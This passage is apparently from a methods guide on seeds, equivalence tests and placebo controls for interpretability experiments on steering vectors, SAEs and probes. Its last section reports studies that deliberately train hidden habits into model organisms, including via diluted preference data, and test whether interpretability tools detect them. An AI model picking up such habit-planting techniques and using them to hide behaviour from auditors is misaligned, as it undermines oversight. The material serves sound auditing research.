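Changing the seed in this study redrew the prompts and the random control directions but did not retrain any model, so the 500 runs give much weaker evidence about other models than about the ones tested.

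### Runs that split into two groups

Averages are misleading when runs end in one of two ways. Chen and colleagues ran one model 20 times, each time starting with a memory in which 10% of the records were false. Ten runs ended with a mostly clean memory and ten with a mostly false one. The average final share of false records was 46%, but no run ended between 31% and 51%.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained on addition and tested on longer sums than those in their training data. At many model sizes, the seeds fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. A study with one seed per size could therefore show the ability improving smoothly with size or appearing suddenly, depending on which seeds were used.

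For results like these, the number of seeds in each group is more informative than a mean and standard deviation. But a few seeds give a poor estimate of how often each outcome occurs. In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues first ran five models with three seeds. Eight runs ended clean, seven ended mostly false, and none had a final share between 0.306 and 0.512. With 44 new seeds, 39 of the 220 runs ended clean and 173 ended mostly false, so the ratio of clean to mostly false runs changed from about one to one to roughly one to four. The other eight runs fell inside the interval that had been empty.

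That interval had to be empty in the original 15 runs, because its ends were two neighbouring results from those runs. By the ranking argument above, a new run lands between two given neighbours about one time in 16. The new runs are better evidence for two groups, because only 3.6% of them fell in the interval, when an even spread would have put 20.6% there.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu and colleagues report a case where three seeds disagreed. For one method, they had the model answer each problem eight times, fine-tuned it on the answers that agreed with the majority, and then counted how many of 175 test problems it had gained and lost.

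| Seed | Problems gained | Problems lost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 11 | +4.0 points |
| 1 | 19 | 29 | −2.8 points |
| 2 | 18 | 24 | −1.0 points |

A study with only seed 0 would have found a net benefit, and a study with only one of the other two seeds would have found net harm. Xu and colleagues conclude only that the method's design doesn't determine the outcome. Three seeds can't support much more, because the 95% interval for the share of seeds with net harm runs from 9% to 99%. The net harm with seed 1 is also established only for these 175 problems. If they are a sample from a larger set, 29 losses against 19 gains could easily be chance (p = 0.19).

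Comparing how often two methods succeed takes far more seeds. A yes-or-no outcome with a rate near one half has a standard deviation of 0.5. With that value, the power formula for two averages gives about 24 seeds per method to detect a difference of 40 percentage points, and 98 to detect a difference of 20. Chen and colleagues ranked their models using three seeds. The model that looked cleanest averaged 15% false records with those seeds and 73% in a retest with seven.

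### Estimating the spread

A standard deviation from a few seeds is itself very uncertain. For normally distributed results, the quantity (n − 1)s²/σ², where s is the estimate and σ the true value, follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Solving for σ gives the 95% interval

s√((n − 1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅) to s√((n − 1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅)

where the two χ² values cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of that distribution. The number of seeds a study needs is proportional to σ², so any error in the spread counts twice over.

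| Seeds in the pilot | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | Seeds really needed, relative to the pilot's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 s to 6.3 s | 0.27 to 39 times |
| 5 | 0.60 s to 2.9 s | 0.36 to 8.3 times |
| 10 | 0.69 s to 1.8 s | 0.47 to 3.3 times |
| 30 | 0.80 s to 1.3 s | 0.63 to 1.8 times |

A standard deviation estimated from three seeds is less than half the true value 22% of the time, and a researcher who relies on such an estimate will plan a study with less than a quarter of the seeds it needs. In the steering example, five seeds gave a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, which implied that detecting a 3-point difference would take roughly 36 seeds per dataset. The interval around that estimate runs from 13 seeds to about 290.

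Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, recommend using an upper confidence bound on the pilot's variance in the formula instead of the estimate itself. In their experiments, this made planning too few runs much less common. With an 80% bound, the steering study would need about 85 seeds per dataset, or $46 of LoRA fine-tuning for both datasets. That is affordable for a 1B model, but the same approach would make a study of SAEs on an 8B model too expensive.

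A pilot can also miss a source of variation. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the variance in final memory came from the seed and how much from the choice of model, in a version of the experiment where the agent started with 45 true records. With three seeds, the seed explained 2.0% of the variance and the model 94.4%. With nine seeds, the seed explained 68.8% and the model 14.2%.

The seed in this study chose the topic and the false statement in the memory, so changing the seed changed the data. On four of the nine topics, all five models ended with a mostly false memory, and on the other five, they all ended with a fairly clean one. The first three topics were probably all from the clean group, which made the choice of topic look unimportant. Three topics picked at random from these nine would all come from the same group one time in six.

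Chen and colleagues also conclude from the nine-seed result that they should have used their budget for more seeds and fewer models. All the models tended to succeed or fail together on a topic, so 45 runs gave about as much information about the overall average as 12 independent ones.

Claims that one method is more stable than another need especially large samples. With three seeds each, one standard deviation must be at least 6.2 times the other for a two-sided test to find a difference. The required ratio falls to 3.1 with five seeds and 2.0 with ten. Xu and colleagues call majority-vote training unstable compared with STaR, a method that keeps only answers known to be correct. STaR improved accuracy by 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points, and the majority-vote results had a standard deviation about 4.7 times as large. This difference is suggestive but falls short of the 6.2 threshold (p = 0.09).

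### Showing that an effect is absent

A non-significant difference across a few seeds is weak evidence that two conditions are the same. Equivalence testing is a better way to test for this. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The researcher then assumes that the true difference is at least δ in either direction and checks whether the data are inconsistent with that assumption.

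The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one against −δ and one against +δ, each at the 5% level. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

With three paired seeds, the multiplier for a 90% interval is 2.92. If s_d is the standard deviation of the three differences, the half-width is

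2.92 × s_d/√3 ≈ 1.7 s_d

The margin must therefore exceed 1.7 standard deviations even if the observed average difference is zero. Any observed difference, in either direction, raises that minimum by its size.

| Seeds per condition | Smallest margin, pairs | Smallest margin, separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 s_d | 1.7 s |
| 5 | 0.95 s_d | 1.2 s |
| 10 | 0.58 s_d | 0.78 s |

Suppose a researcher compares a steering vector with no vector on three fine-tuned models, and mentions of Italian food change by −4, 0 and +4 points. The average change is zero, but the 90% interval runs from −6.7 to +6.7, so the researcher can't rule out an average effect of 6 points, the size of the effect in the original example.

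To have an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when the true difference is zero, Knopov and Shvai's formula requires about

n = 17.1 × (s/δ)²

runs per condition, slightly more than it takes to detect a difference of size δ. They add a correction for small samples and advise against relying on the result below five runs.

They applied the method to an earlier comparison of two ways to train an image model, with two runs each. The score was AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. The two averages were within 0.006 of each other, inside the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the equivalence test gave p = 0.33. Given the spread in those runs, a study of this size had only about a 3% chance of demonstrating equivalence, and an 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method. Because the spread was estimated from so few runs,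 the 95% interval for the required number of runs per method was 4 to 3,542.

The choice of margin can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of designs for routing tokens to different parts of a network. Five pairs count as equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the loss, and all ten do with a margin of 0.03. Two seeds of a single design differed by 0.013, about two-thirds of the stricter margin.

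*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) gives a good template for interpretability. It tests whether a probe with a hidden layer performs about the same as a linear probe, to within 0.03 in a correlation. For each of ten models, it averages the difference over seeds, then applies the test to the ten averages. This makes the model the unit of analysis, which a claim about models in general requires. The test can succeed only if the ten averages have a standard deviation below about 0.05.

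Three runs can pass an equivalence test merely because so little differs between them that the interval is narrow. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports equivalence within 5 percentage points from three paired runs, but notes that the runs differed only through randomness on the model provider's servers, and treats the result as suggestive.

When nobody can justify a margin in advance, a researcher can report the smallest margin the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this in a study of what language models can report about their own computation. With over 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant, so it is more useful to report how large the effect could be. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns that such a bound excludes only larger effects, and that a wide bound is inconclusive.

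Xu and colleagues checked whether self-training made their model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A test with 10 prompts suggested a drop of 10 points. With 50 prompts, three repetitions gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. They report that any change is probably smaller than about 11 points, but do not claim that self-training leaves refusals intact.

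## Placebo controls: which to run and how many

If a vector raises a model's mentions of Italian food, more training seeds can't show whether a random vector would have raised them just as much, so a study also needs placebo controls. When the placebo runs on an existing model, 19 draws are the fewest that can give a p-value of 0.05, and 99 often take little more compute. A placebo that has to be trained takes as much compute as the real experiment, so most small studies can run only a few.

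### What each control rules out

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op patch (activations replaced with an exact copy) | The code that edits the model | Any change to the activations | A bug in the code |
| Random direction of equal length | The layer, the tokens and the size of the push | The learned direction | Any push of this size has the effect |
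| Vector from shuffled labels | The texts, the averaging and the final length | The link between texts and labels | These texts give such a vector whatever the labels |
| Random direction matched on disruption | The amount of change on unrelated prompts | The learned direction | The vector works by disturbing the model in general |
| Random heads in the same layers | The number of heads ablated in each layer | The choice of heads | Ablating any heads there does the same damage |
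| Randomly initialised network | The architecture, the input text and the analysis | Everything the network learned | The finding comes from the text or the architecture |
| SAE with random parts | The SAE's size, sparsity and training data | Some of what the SAE learned | An SAE can score well without learning features |
| Fine-tuning on harmless or shuffled data | The number of examples and training steps | The unusual behaviour | Any fine-tuning produces the result |

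A no-op patch needs only one run, because it should leave the output unchanged apart from rounding. If the edit passes through an SAE, the matching control replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction without editing any features. This changes the output because the reconstruction is imperfect, so the researcher should measure the effect of editing a feature relative to the control's output.

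The other controls a study needs depend on the exact claim. A claim that a vector raises mentions of Italian food requires a comparison with a random direction. A claim that fine-tuning on Italian answers created the vector also requires a comparison with a model fine-tuned on something else. This second control matters for the method Szablewski and colleagues used, which subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, because any fine-tuning would give a non-zero difference.

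### Three placebos for a steering vector

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested contrastive steering vectors for seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, in four models with seven or eight billion weights. For each two-answer test question, Raj measured how much steering shifted probability toward the intended answer. The average gain across 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength was 0.124 (interval 0.105 to 0.144). Raj then drew 20 placebo vectors of each of three kinds for every combination, and the average gain for each kind was close to zero.

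A random direction of equal length is the easiest of the three controls to beat. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one has a standard deviation of 1/√d. Three of Raj's models have 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. A random direction therefore has almost no overlap with the real vector and may have little effect on the model.

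The second placebo swaps the two labels in each pair of texts with probability one half, averages the differences as before, and rescales the result to the length of the real vector. This is a stricter test because the shuffled vector may still have a sizeable component along the real one. Random signs shrink both the length of the average and its component along the real vector by a factor of about √N, where N is the number of pairs, so the ratio between them, the cosine similarity, doesn't shrink. If the difference within a single pair typically has a cosine of 0.3 with the real vector, the shuffled vector's cosine will typically be about that size too, but negative half the time.

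These opposite effects cancel in the average, so an average near zero doesn't mean each shuffled-label vector has no effect. Raj also found that the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its placebos in 96% of combinations when the placebos were random directions, but in only 72% when they came from shuffled labels. In Llama 3.1, it beat the shuffled-label percentile in 17 of 32 combinations.

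For the third placebo, Raj adjusted the strength of each random direction until it disturbed the model as much as the real vector did. Raj measured the disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (how far one set of probabilities is from another) for the next token on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours. About 95% of the directions met the requirement to match the real vector within 10%. The real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of these placebos in 84% of combinations.

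Raj's results support the claim that these vectors usually, but not always, depend on the labels. The 109 combinations provide less evidence than 109 independent tests would, because they come from only 28 vectors, one for each pair of model and behaviour, applied at different strengths and in both directions.

### Random heads and random places to edit

Xu compares each claimed set of attention heads with a random set that has the same number of heads in each layer and shares none with the claimed set. In one test, a GPT-2-style model with 124 million weights had to continue a repeated sequence of tokens. Ablating six claimed heads reduced accuracy from 16.1% to 0.85%, while ablating one matched random set reduced it to 10.6%. The first drop is 15.3 points and the second is 5.5, so the ratio is 2.8, though Xu gives it as "about 4".

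The placebo did more than a third as much damage as the claimed heads, and one draw can't show whether that is typical. The placebo may have included another copying head by chance. A later screen of the same model found one in layer 8 that wasn't among the six. The placebo used three of the nine remaining heads in that layer, so it had a one-in-three chance of including that head.

Xu recommends at least five random sets when the placebo has a large effect, but running more is easy. In theory, running the model on the 2,000 test sequences of 256 tokens takes about one second on an A100, so 99 random sets would take less than two minutes, and there are 41,580 possible sets to draw from. A claim about a single head allows far fewer placebos. In a layer with 12 heads, only 11 are available, and even if the claimed head does more damage than all of them, it had a one in 12 chance of ranking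 first by luck.

A placebo can also fail because the researcher puts less effort into it than into the real intervention. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* starts from a published method that makes a model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The method picks the heads whose activations best allow a probe to predict whether an answer is true. It then adds the average difference between activations on true and false answers to each head's output. The same edit did much worse when applied to 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

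The study then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. The optimised edits at the random heads were often as effective as those at the chosen heads, and about as effective as an update to all the heads. Of 24 random heads tried one at a time, five were also enough on their own, though none of them had stood out in the probe.

The first comparison was unfair because the method used the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the edits. At heads where the probe did badly, the average difference was mostly noise, so the placebo combined a random location with a poor edit. The chosen and placebo locations should get the same amount of optimisation.

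A successful optimised edit seems to show only where it's possible to control truthfulness, so it doesn't establish where the model normally computes it. Ablating the heads tests that more directly, because it adds no new behaviour.

### Networks and SAEs that haven't learned

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues passed 300 film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Several of the main directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive (p < 0.05), and a simple probe predicted whether it was positive better than chance. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon found brain activity related to human emotions, because the researchers deliberately left out the correction for testing many places at once.

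A probe can succeed on a random network because the network still turns different words into different activations, so the probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews. If a claim is about what the network learned in training, the baseline is therefore the probe's accuracy on a random network, not 50%. Méloux and colleagues consider beating that baseline a very low bar, but when they made the comparison formally, some probing results disappeared and the rest became much smaller.

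Another low-compute check is to probe for something the model doesn't have to work out. In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) had models play 144 simple games against an opponent. Probes predicted the model's choice from its activations with a score of 0.79 to 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In three of the four models, probes predicted a single payoff printed in the prompt about as well, with scores of 0.80 to 0.83. So a high probe score in this setting is weak evidence that the model has compared its options.

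SAEs have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on several randomised versions of each. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 features per SAE, then judged whether the tokens marked in a set of texts fitted that description. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent meaning. Those scores were close to chance, which shows that the test can detect meaningless features.

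The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models, so a researcher can't assume that the placebo will score equally well at every model size. The method of randomising also mattered. One version used the network's starting weights, and another drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The redrawn version was closer to the trained model on several measures, probably because training changes the scale of the weights. The redrawn version is the fairer placebo for a claim about what the weights have learned, because it removes the learned pattern but keeps the scale.

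One measure did separate the two. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's activity on token i. A feature that responds only to "pasta" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of 2. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random ones, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. A description of such a feature is easy to write and easy to check, which may explain the high scores.

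Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random instead. One version fixed the decoder, which holds the feature directions, at its random starting values. Another fixed the encoder, which decides when each feature is active. A third let the feature directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

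| Measure | SAE with random parts | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in activations explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start, which leaves considerable room for learning. At least the explained-variance figure seems to come from this version. The comparison of feature descriptions also used only one run of each SAE.

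Even so, Korznikov and colleagues make a good case that high scores on these measures don't show that an SAE found the model's own features. Their second experiment supports this using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features with realistic frequencies. Three of four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. Neither experiment shows that SAE features are meaningless, but a researcher who wants to claim that a feature is real needs a measure on which the placebo does badly.

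### How many draws a p-value needs

The results of many placebo draws form a null distribution, the spread of outcomes to expect if the claimed ingredient does nothing. Suppose there are m placebo draws, and b of them match or beat the real result. If the ingredient does nothing, the real result is just one more draw, equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it ranks in the top b + 1 is

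p = (1 + b)/(1 + m)

Leaving out the ones would give p = 0 whenever no placebo matched the real result, which no finite number of draws can justify.

In the steering example, the real vector raised mentions of Italian food by 6 points. If 19 random vectors all give less than 6 points, p is 1/20, or 0.05. If one of them gives 7 points, p is 2/20, or 0.10. With only five random vectors, p can't go below 1/6, or about 0.17, even if the real effect is 50 points.

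The last column of this table assumes that the real result would beat 99% of all possible placebos.

| Placebo draws | Smallest p | Placebos that may match the real result with p ≤ 0.05 | Chance of p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | Can't reach 0.05 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.17 | Can't reach 0.05 | 0% |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0 | 83% |
| 39 | 0.025 | 1 | 94% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 4 | 99.7% |

With 19 placebo draws, a good result fails about one time in six because a single placebo happens to do well. This almost never happens with 99 draws, and generating the extra answers for the vector on a 1B model takes little enough compute to make 99 a sensible default.

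Twenty draws are also too few to locate a 97.5th percentile, since the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. Common software would place that percentile between the two highest values, so a vector with no special effect would exceed it 4.8% to 9.5% of the time rather than the intended 2.5%. Raj correctly treats the percentages above as descriptive. Testing all 109 combinations separately with Holm's correction would require at least 2,179 placebos for each.

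The experiment that edited attention heads has the same limit. Sixteen random sets can't give a rank p-value below 1/17, or 0.059, so the reported 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ must depend on further assumptions or on counting more than one result per set. Five of the 24 random single heads matched the best available edit, so a claimed head that did equally well would have p = 6/25, or 0.24.

When each placebo is expensive, a researcher can assume that placebo results follow a normal distribution. With a mean of x̄ and a standard deviation of s from m draws, the real result must lie outside

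x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/m)

to be significant at 0.05. The term 1/m allows for uncertainty in the placebo average. With three draws, the real result must be 5.0 standard deviations from that average, with five draws 3.0, and with ten draws 2.4. Three draws can't show whether the normal assumption is reasonable, so someone with only three shuffled fits should report all three values and not base the claim on a p-value.

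Both methods require the researcher to treat the real result exactly like the placebos. If someone tries nine steering strengths for the real vector and reports the best result, they also need to try nine for each placebo and report its best. Raj avoided this problem by choosing the layer and strength on one set of questions and measuring the gain on another.

### Counting outputs or directions

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, ran an unusually thorough set of placebos, and the number of draws affects what the placebos show. They suppressed three SAE features at once in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The features seemed to concern philosophy and self-description, yet the model inserted invented codes such as "Vc. 100+" into recipes and repair instructions. An automatic detector found these codes in 7 of 72 outputs (9.7%).

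The placebo was a set of random directions strong enough to change the activations' length and angle by about as much as the three features together did. With five directions, none of 240 outputs contained the codes, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1.6% on the rate. With 50 directions, the detector flagged 6 of 2,400 outputs, which lowers the upper bound to 0.54%.

Those bounds treat each output as an independent observation. That is reasonable for estimating how often, on average, outputs from random directions contain such codes. But a test of whether some random directions produce them regularly should count each direction as one observation. If none of five random directions produces any codes, up to 45% of random directions could still produce them, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45).

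In the larger run, the six flagged outputs came from 5 of the 50 directions, or 10%, with an interval from about 4% to 21%. If one direction in ten produces a flag, a test with five directions will include none that do 59% of the time.

The rank formula gives a p-value that treats each direction as one observation. Each of the 50 directions produced 48 outputs, and the worst had two flags (4.2%). None reached the real features' rate of 9.7%, so p is 1/51, or 0.02. The first five directions alone would have given 0.17. It is therefore better to spread 2,400 outputs over many directions than to concentrate them on a few. On Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's laptop, 2,400 outputs would take about two hours.

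They also tested whether suppressing any three features would have the same effect. They suppressed five other sets of three, matched on combined length, and found no codes in 360 outputs. They conclude that the effect is specific to the original features. But with five sets, p is again 0.17. Testing nineteen sets would take a little over an hour on the same laptop, if the SAE contains enough suitable features.

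Even the 0.02 may be too favourable, because the detector flags "Vc." followed by a number, a pattern that seems to come from the damaged recipes. The detector would miss a random direction that ruined recipes in a different way. A general test for repetitive or broken text flagged 8.5% of outputs from the random directions and 4.2% from the three features. The evidence supports the claim that these features cause a specific kind of damage, but not that they cause more damage overall than random directions.

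### Shuffling the right thing

A shuffled-label test can use the wrong null distribution even with thousands of draws. Before steering, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen searched about 32,000 SAE features for ones that were more active when the model answered questions about itself than when it wrote recipes or repair instructions. They shuffled the answers between the groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference for any feature each time. These largest differences averaged 1.43, compared with 31.55 in the real data. No shuffle came close to the real value, so p is 1/201.

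Recording the largest difference in each shuffle was a good choice because it repeats the search through all the features. Otherwise, the best of 32,000 real features would have been compared with a typical placebo feature. However, the shuffle moved answers individually, and nearly 4,000 answers came from only 40 prompts. Answers to the same prompt resemble one another, so shuffling them separately makes the null distribution too narrow. Moving all the answers to a prompt together would fix that. The conclusion would probably survive because the gap is so large, but it is a modest conclusion, since few people would expect identical activations for philosophy and tomato soup.

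Ferraz and colleagues found one direction in the activations for how strongly a game's payoffs favoured an action and another for the model's choice, then measured the angle between them. Models tend to choose actions with higher payoffs, so the two directions would be somewhat aligned even if the network never combined the two kinds of information. Ferraz and colleagues therefore shuffled the games to preserve the relation between payoff and choice but break their link to the activations. Three of the four models showed more alignment than this control, and only in their later layers. A simpler shuffle that separated payoffs from choices would have exaggerated the extra alignment.

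When there are few possible arrangements, a researcher can try them all. Raj tested whether steering vectors that point in similar directions also have similar effects on each other's behaviours. The data contained 1,176 measurements but only seven behaviours, so Raj relabelled the behaviours in every possible way, which gives 7! = 5,040 arrangements. The reported p-value, 1.98 × 10⁻⁴, is 1/5,040, so the true labelling ranked first. The formula doesn't need the extra 1 here because the 5,040 arrangements already include the true labelling. Even with a good null distribution, a small p-value doesn't mean the effect is large, and the correlation here was only 0.29.

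### Placebos that have effects of their own

Strong random directions are rarely inert placebos. In the study by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, random directions reduced the variety of words in the model's answers to 65% of normal, the same as suppressing a single real feature. Most recipes from the first five random directions still had a sensible structure and included tomatoes or olive oil, so the model could do the task, but less well.

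A study needs to measure the model's behavior without any edit, with the placebo and with the real edit. Suppose 2% of answers mention Italian food without steering, random vectors raise this to 5%, and the real vector raises it to 8%. The total effect is 6 points, but only 3 of them depend on the vector's direction. Reporting only the difference from the unsteered model would make the direction's effect look twice as large as it is, and readers who saw only the difference from the placebo would not learn that random vectors also raise the rate.

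Subtracting the placebo's effect becomes unreliable when accuracy is near a limit. In Xu's 124-million-parameter model, ablating the claimed heads reduced accuracy almost to zero, so it could hardly have fallen further. The 9.8-point difference from the placebo may therefore understate how much more the claimed heads matter than the placebo heads.

Placebo ablations can improve performance. On the harder version of the secret-code task, ablating a matched set of control heads in Xu's 51-million-weight model raised accuracy from 22% to 34%, while ablating another random set lowered it to 20%. Someone who ran only the first set would overestimate the claimed heads' specific effect on that task.

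If a placebo has a large effect, the researcher should first check whether it overlaps with the vector or heads being tested, as a shuffled-label vector or a random set of heads can. If it does, the placebo makes the test too strict. If it doesn't, and many draws have similar effects, the simplest explanation is that the original result came mostly from disrupting the model. Lowering the steering strength can help separate a specific effect from disruption, since a specific effect may survive at a strength where random directions no longer have one.

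### Placebos that have to be trained

Random directions, shuffled labels and random heads all use a fixed model, so a hundred draws may cost less than a dollar. Probing a random network also takes little compute, because the network needs no training and fitting a probe takes seconds. Running SAEs on random networks costs more, because each placebo requires a new SAE. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 A100-hours each, or $24 at $2 an hour, so nineteen would cost about $460.

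Trained placebos vary from seed to seed, as the real runs do. In the steering example, the five real seeds gave increases of 0, 4, 6, 8 and 12 points. Suppose the researcher fine-tunes one more model on ordinary food answers and its vector gives 2 points. That is below the real average, but one of the real seeds gave even less, so the single placebo model can't show that training on Italian answers made a difference. With five placebo seeds, the exact test from earlier could give a p-value as low as 0.008.

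The placebo's data determines what this comparison tests. Ordinary answers about many cuisines would show whether fine-tuning on food is enough to produce the effect. Shuffling the Italian answers among unrelated questions would keep every Italian word but remove the link between food questions and Italian dishes. The shuffled version is the stricter control, because a model trained on thousands of mentions of Italian dishes may mention them more often anyway. Both placebos should use the same number of examples and training steps as the original fine-tuning, and the researcher should extract their vectors with the same code and texts.

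Random directions and placebo fine-tunes test different claims, so a study that makes both claims needs both controls. Running a thousand random directions on each of the five fine-tuned models would show very precisely whether each vector beats a random push. It would not show what a different fine-tuning set would have produced, because all five models learned from the same kind of data. Testing that requires a placebo fine-tune, which doesn't show whether the real vector beats a random direction in the same model. Random directions need no extra training, so a study can run many of them and reserve the extra training for the claim about fine-tuning.

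## More seeds or more model families

Once the Italian vector has outperformed its placebos in OLMo, a researcher can use the remaining compute for more OLMo seeds or for a second model family. The second family usually provides better evidence for a claim about language models in general, as long as the method is tested fairly there. If the claim is about one training recipe, only new seeds of that recipe add evidence.

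### When a second family is worth more

Suppose a study tests f families with n training seeds in each and averages the results. F is the variance of the true effect between families, and S is the variance between seeds within a family. As an estimate of the effect in language models generally, the average has variance

Var = F/f + S/(f × n)

Adding seeds shrinks only the second term, which depends on the total number of runs, f × n. So if a run takes the same compute in every family, spreading the same number of runs over more families never makes the average less precise.

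In the steering example, five OLMo seeds gave an average increase of 6 points, with S = 20. The table shows the standard error of the average, in points, for a large and a small difference between families.

| Design | F = 36 | F = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Five OLMo seeds | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| Ten OLMo seeds | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Five OLMo seeds and five Gemma seeds | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Five OLMo seeds and one Gemma seed | 4.9 | 2.5 |

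When F is 36, five more OLMo seeds are almost worthless, and even a single Gemma seed helps far more.

In the last row, a researcher has to adapt the code and find a new steering strength for Gemma, which uses up the equivalent of four runs. (With unequal numbers of seeds, the variance is the sum of F + S/n over the families, divided by f².) When F is 1, that researcher should stay with OLMo, because the standard error is 2.5 with Gemma included and 1.7 with ten OLMo seeds. Giving OLMo's average more weight would lower the 2.5 only to 2.0.

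A small study can't estimate F, because one family gives no information about it and two give very little. If the average is 6 points in OLMo and 4 in Gemma, an interval computed from those two averages uses a multiplier of 12.7 and runs from −7.7 to 17.7 points. A planner has to rely on larger studies to judge how much families differ.

### The model organism lottery

Szablewski and colleagues varied the training method, the training data, the order of the data and the base model, so their study allows a rough comparison of these sources of variation. They trained each of their three habits into a model in seven ways, using three kinds of fine-tuning:

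- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and teaches the model to prefer the one that shows the habit.
- Transcript distillation uses example conversations that show the habit.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning uses invented texts, such as news articles and advertisements, that convey the habit indirectly.

They ran each kind once on habit data alone and once on an equal mix of habit and unrelated data. The seventh method, integrated DPO, repeated OLMo's original preference training on about 378,000 pairs, with the habit in less than 2.5% of them. This is closer to how a developer might introduce an unwanted habit by accident.

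A model that shows a habit more often may be easier to diagnose for that reason alone. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until all versions of a habit appeared about equally often on relevant prompts. In OLMo, the Italian food habit appeared in roughly 12% of answers and the submarine habit in roughly 77%.

They then tried to detect the habits with four interpretability methods: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. They mostly used the difference between the trained model's activations and its ancestor's. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. For oracles and steering, a second language model that had not been told the habit had to guess it. The logit lens converts activations at a given layer directly into word probabilities, and the Jacobian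 lens does the same with a correction for changes between layers. For the two lenses, a grader that had been told the habit picked out the relevant words.

The training method made a large difference. Guesses based on activation oracles were right 41% of the time on average across the trained models, but only 11% for integrated DPO. With oracles and steering, integrated DPO was the hardest or second-hardest version to diagnose for nearly every habit and base model. The other methods had no consistent order. Mixing in unrelated data lowered oracle accuracy substantially in two of eight OLMo comparisons, raised it in two and barely changed it in four.

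The ranking could also depend on the layer. At OLMo's last layer, the logit lens gave submarine-related words 69% of the probability in the model trained on unmixed conversations and 3% in the integrated one. One layer earlier, the figure for the unmixed model was 0.3%, the lowest of the five versions tested.

The results also changed when Szablewski and colleagues generated new training data for the submarine habit. The models were generally harder to diagnose with the logit lens and steering, and the training methods ranked differently. The habit's rate fell from 77% to 68% in one version but rose in both versions that used ordinary DPO, so weaker habits can't explain the whole pattern.

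Scores for each of the seven methods usually changed little across three data orders, and the exceptions were small compared with the gaps between methods. However, this check covered only the cake-baking habit, which was hard to detect with any data order. Scores near the bottom of a scale have little room to vary, so scores for the Italian or submarine habit might have varied more.

A fine-tuning run took about half an hour on an A100, except for integrated DPO, which took 16 H100-hours. Training the other six versions of the Italian habit on two more data orders each would therefore cost about $12, though analysing the 12 extra models would be a larger job.

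The ranking of training methods held only partly when the base model changed from OLMo to Gemma. For the Italian habit, the two families gave similar rankings with oracles and steering. For cake baking the rankings differed substantially, and for submarines the results were mixed. Each Gemma ranking came from one run per method, so some of the disagreement could be due to chance.

Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 further models on answers written by one of their model organisms or by a model instructed to show the habit, always using a teacher from the other family. When the teacher was a trained model organism, oracle accuracy averaged 16%, although the new models showed the habit about as often as their teachers. A claim about model organisms in general therefore has to cover training methods as well as families. If a study tries m methods in each of f families, with n seeds for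 each combination, the variance is

F/f + M/m + I/(f × m) + S/(f × m × n)

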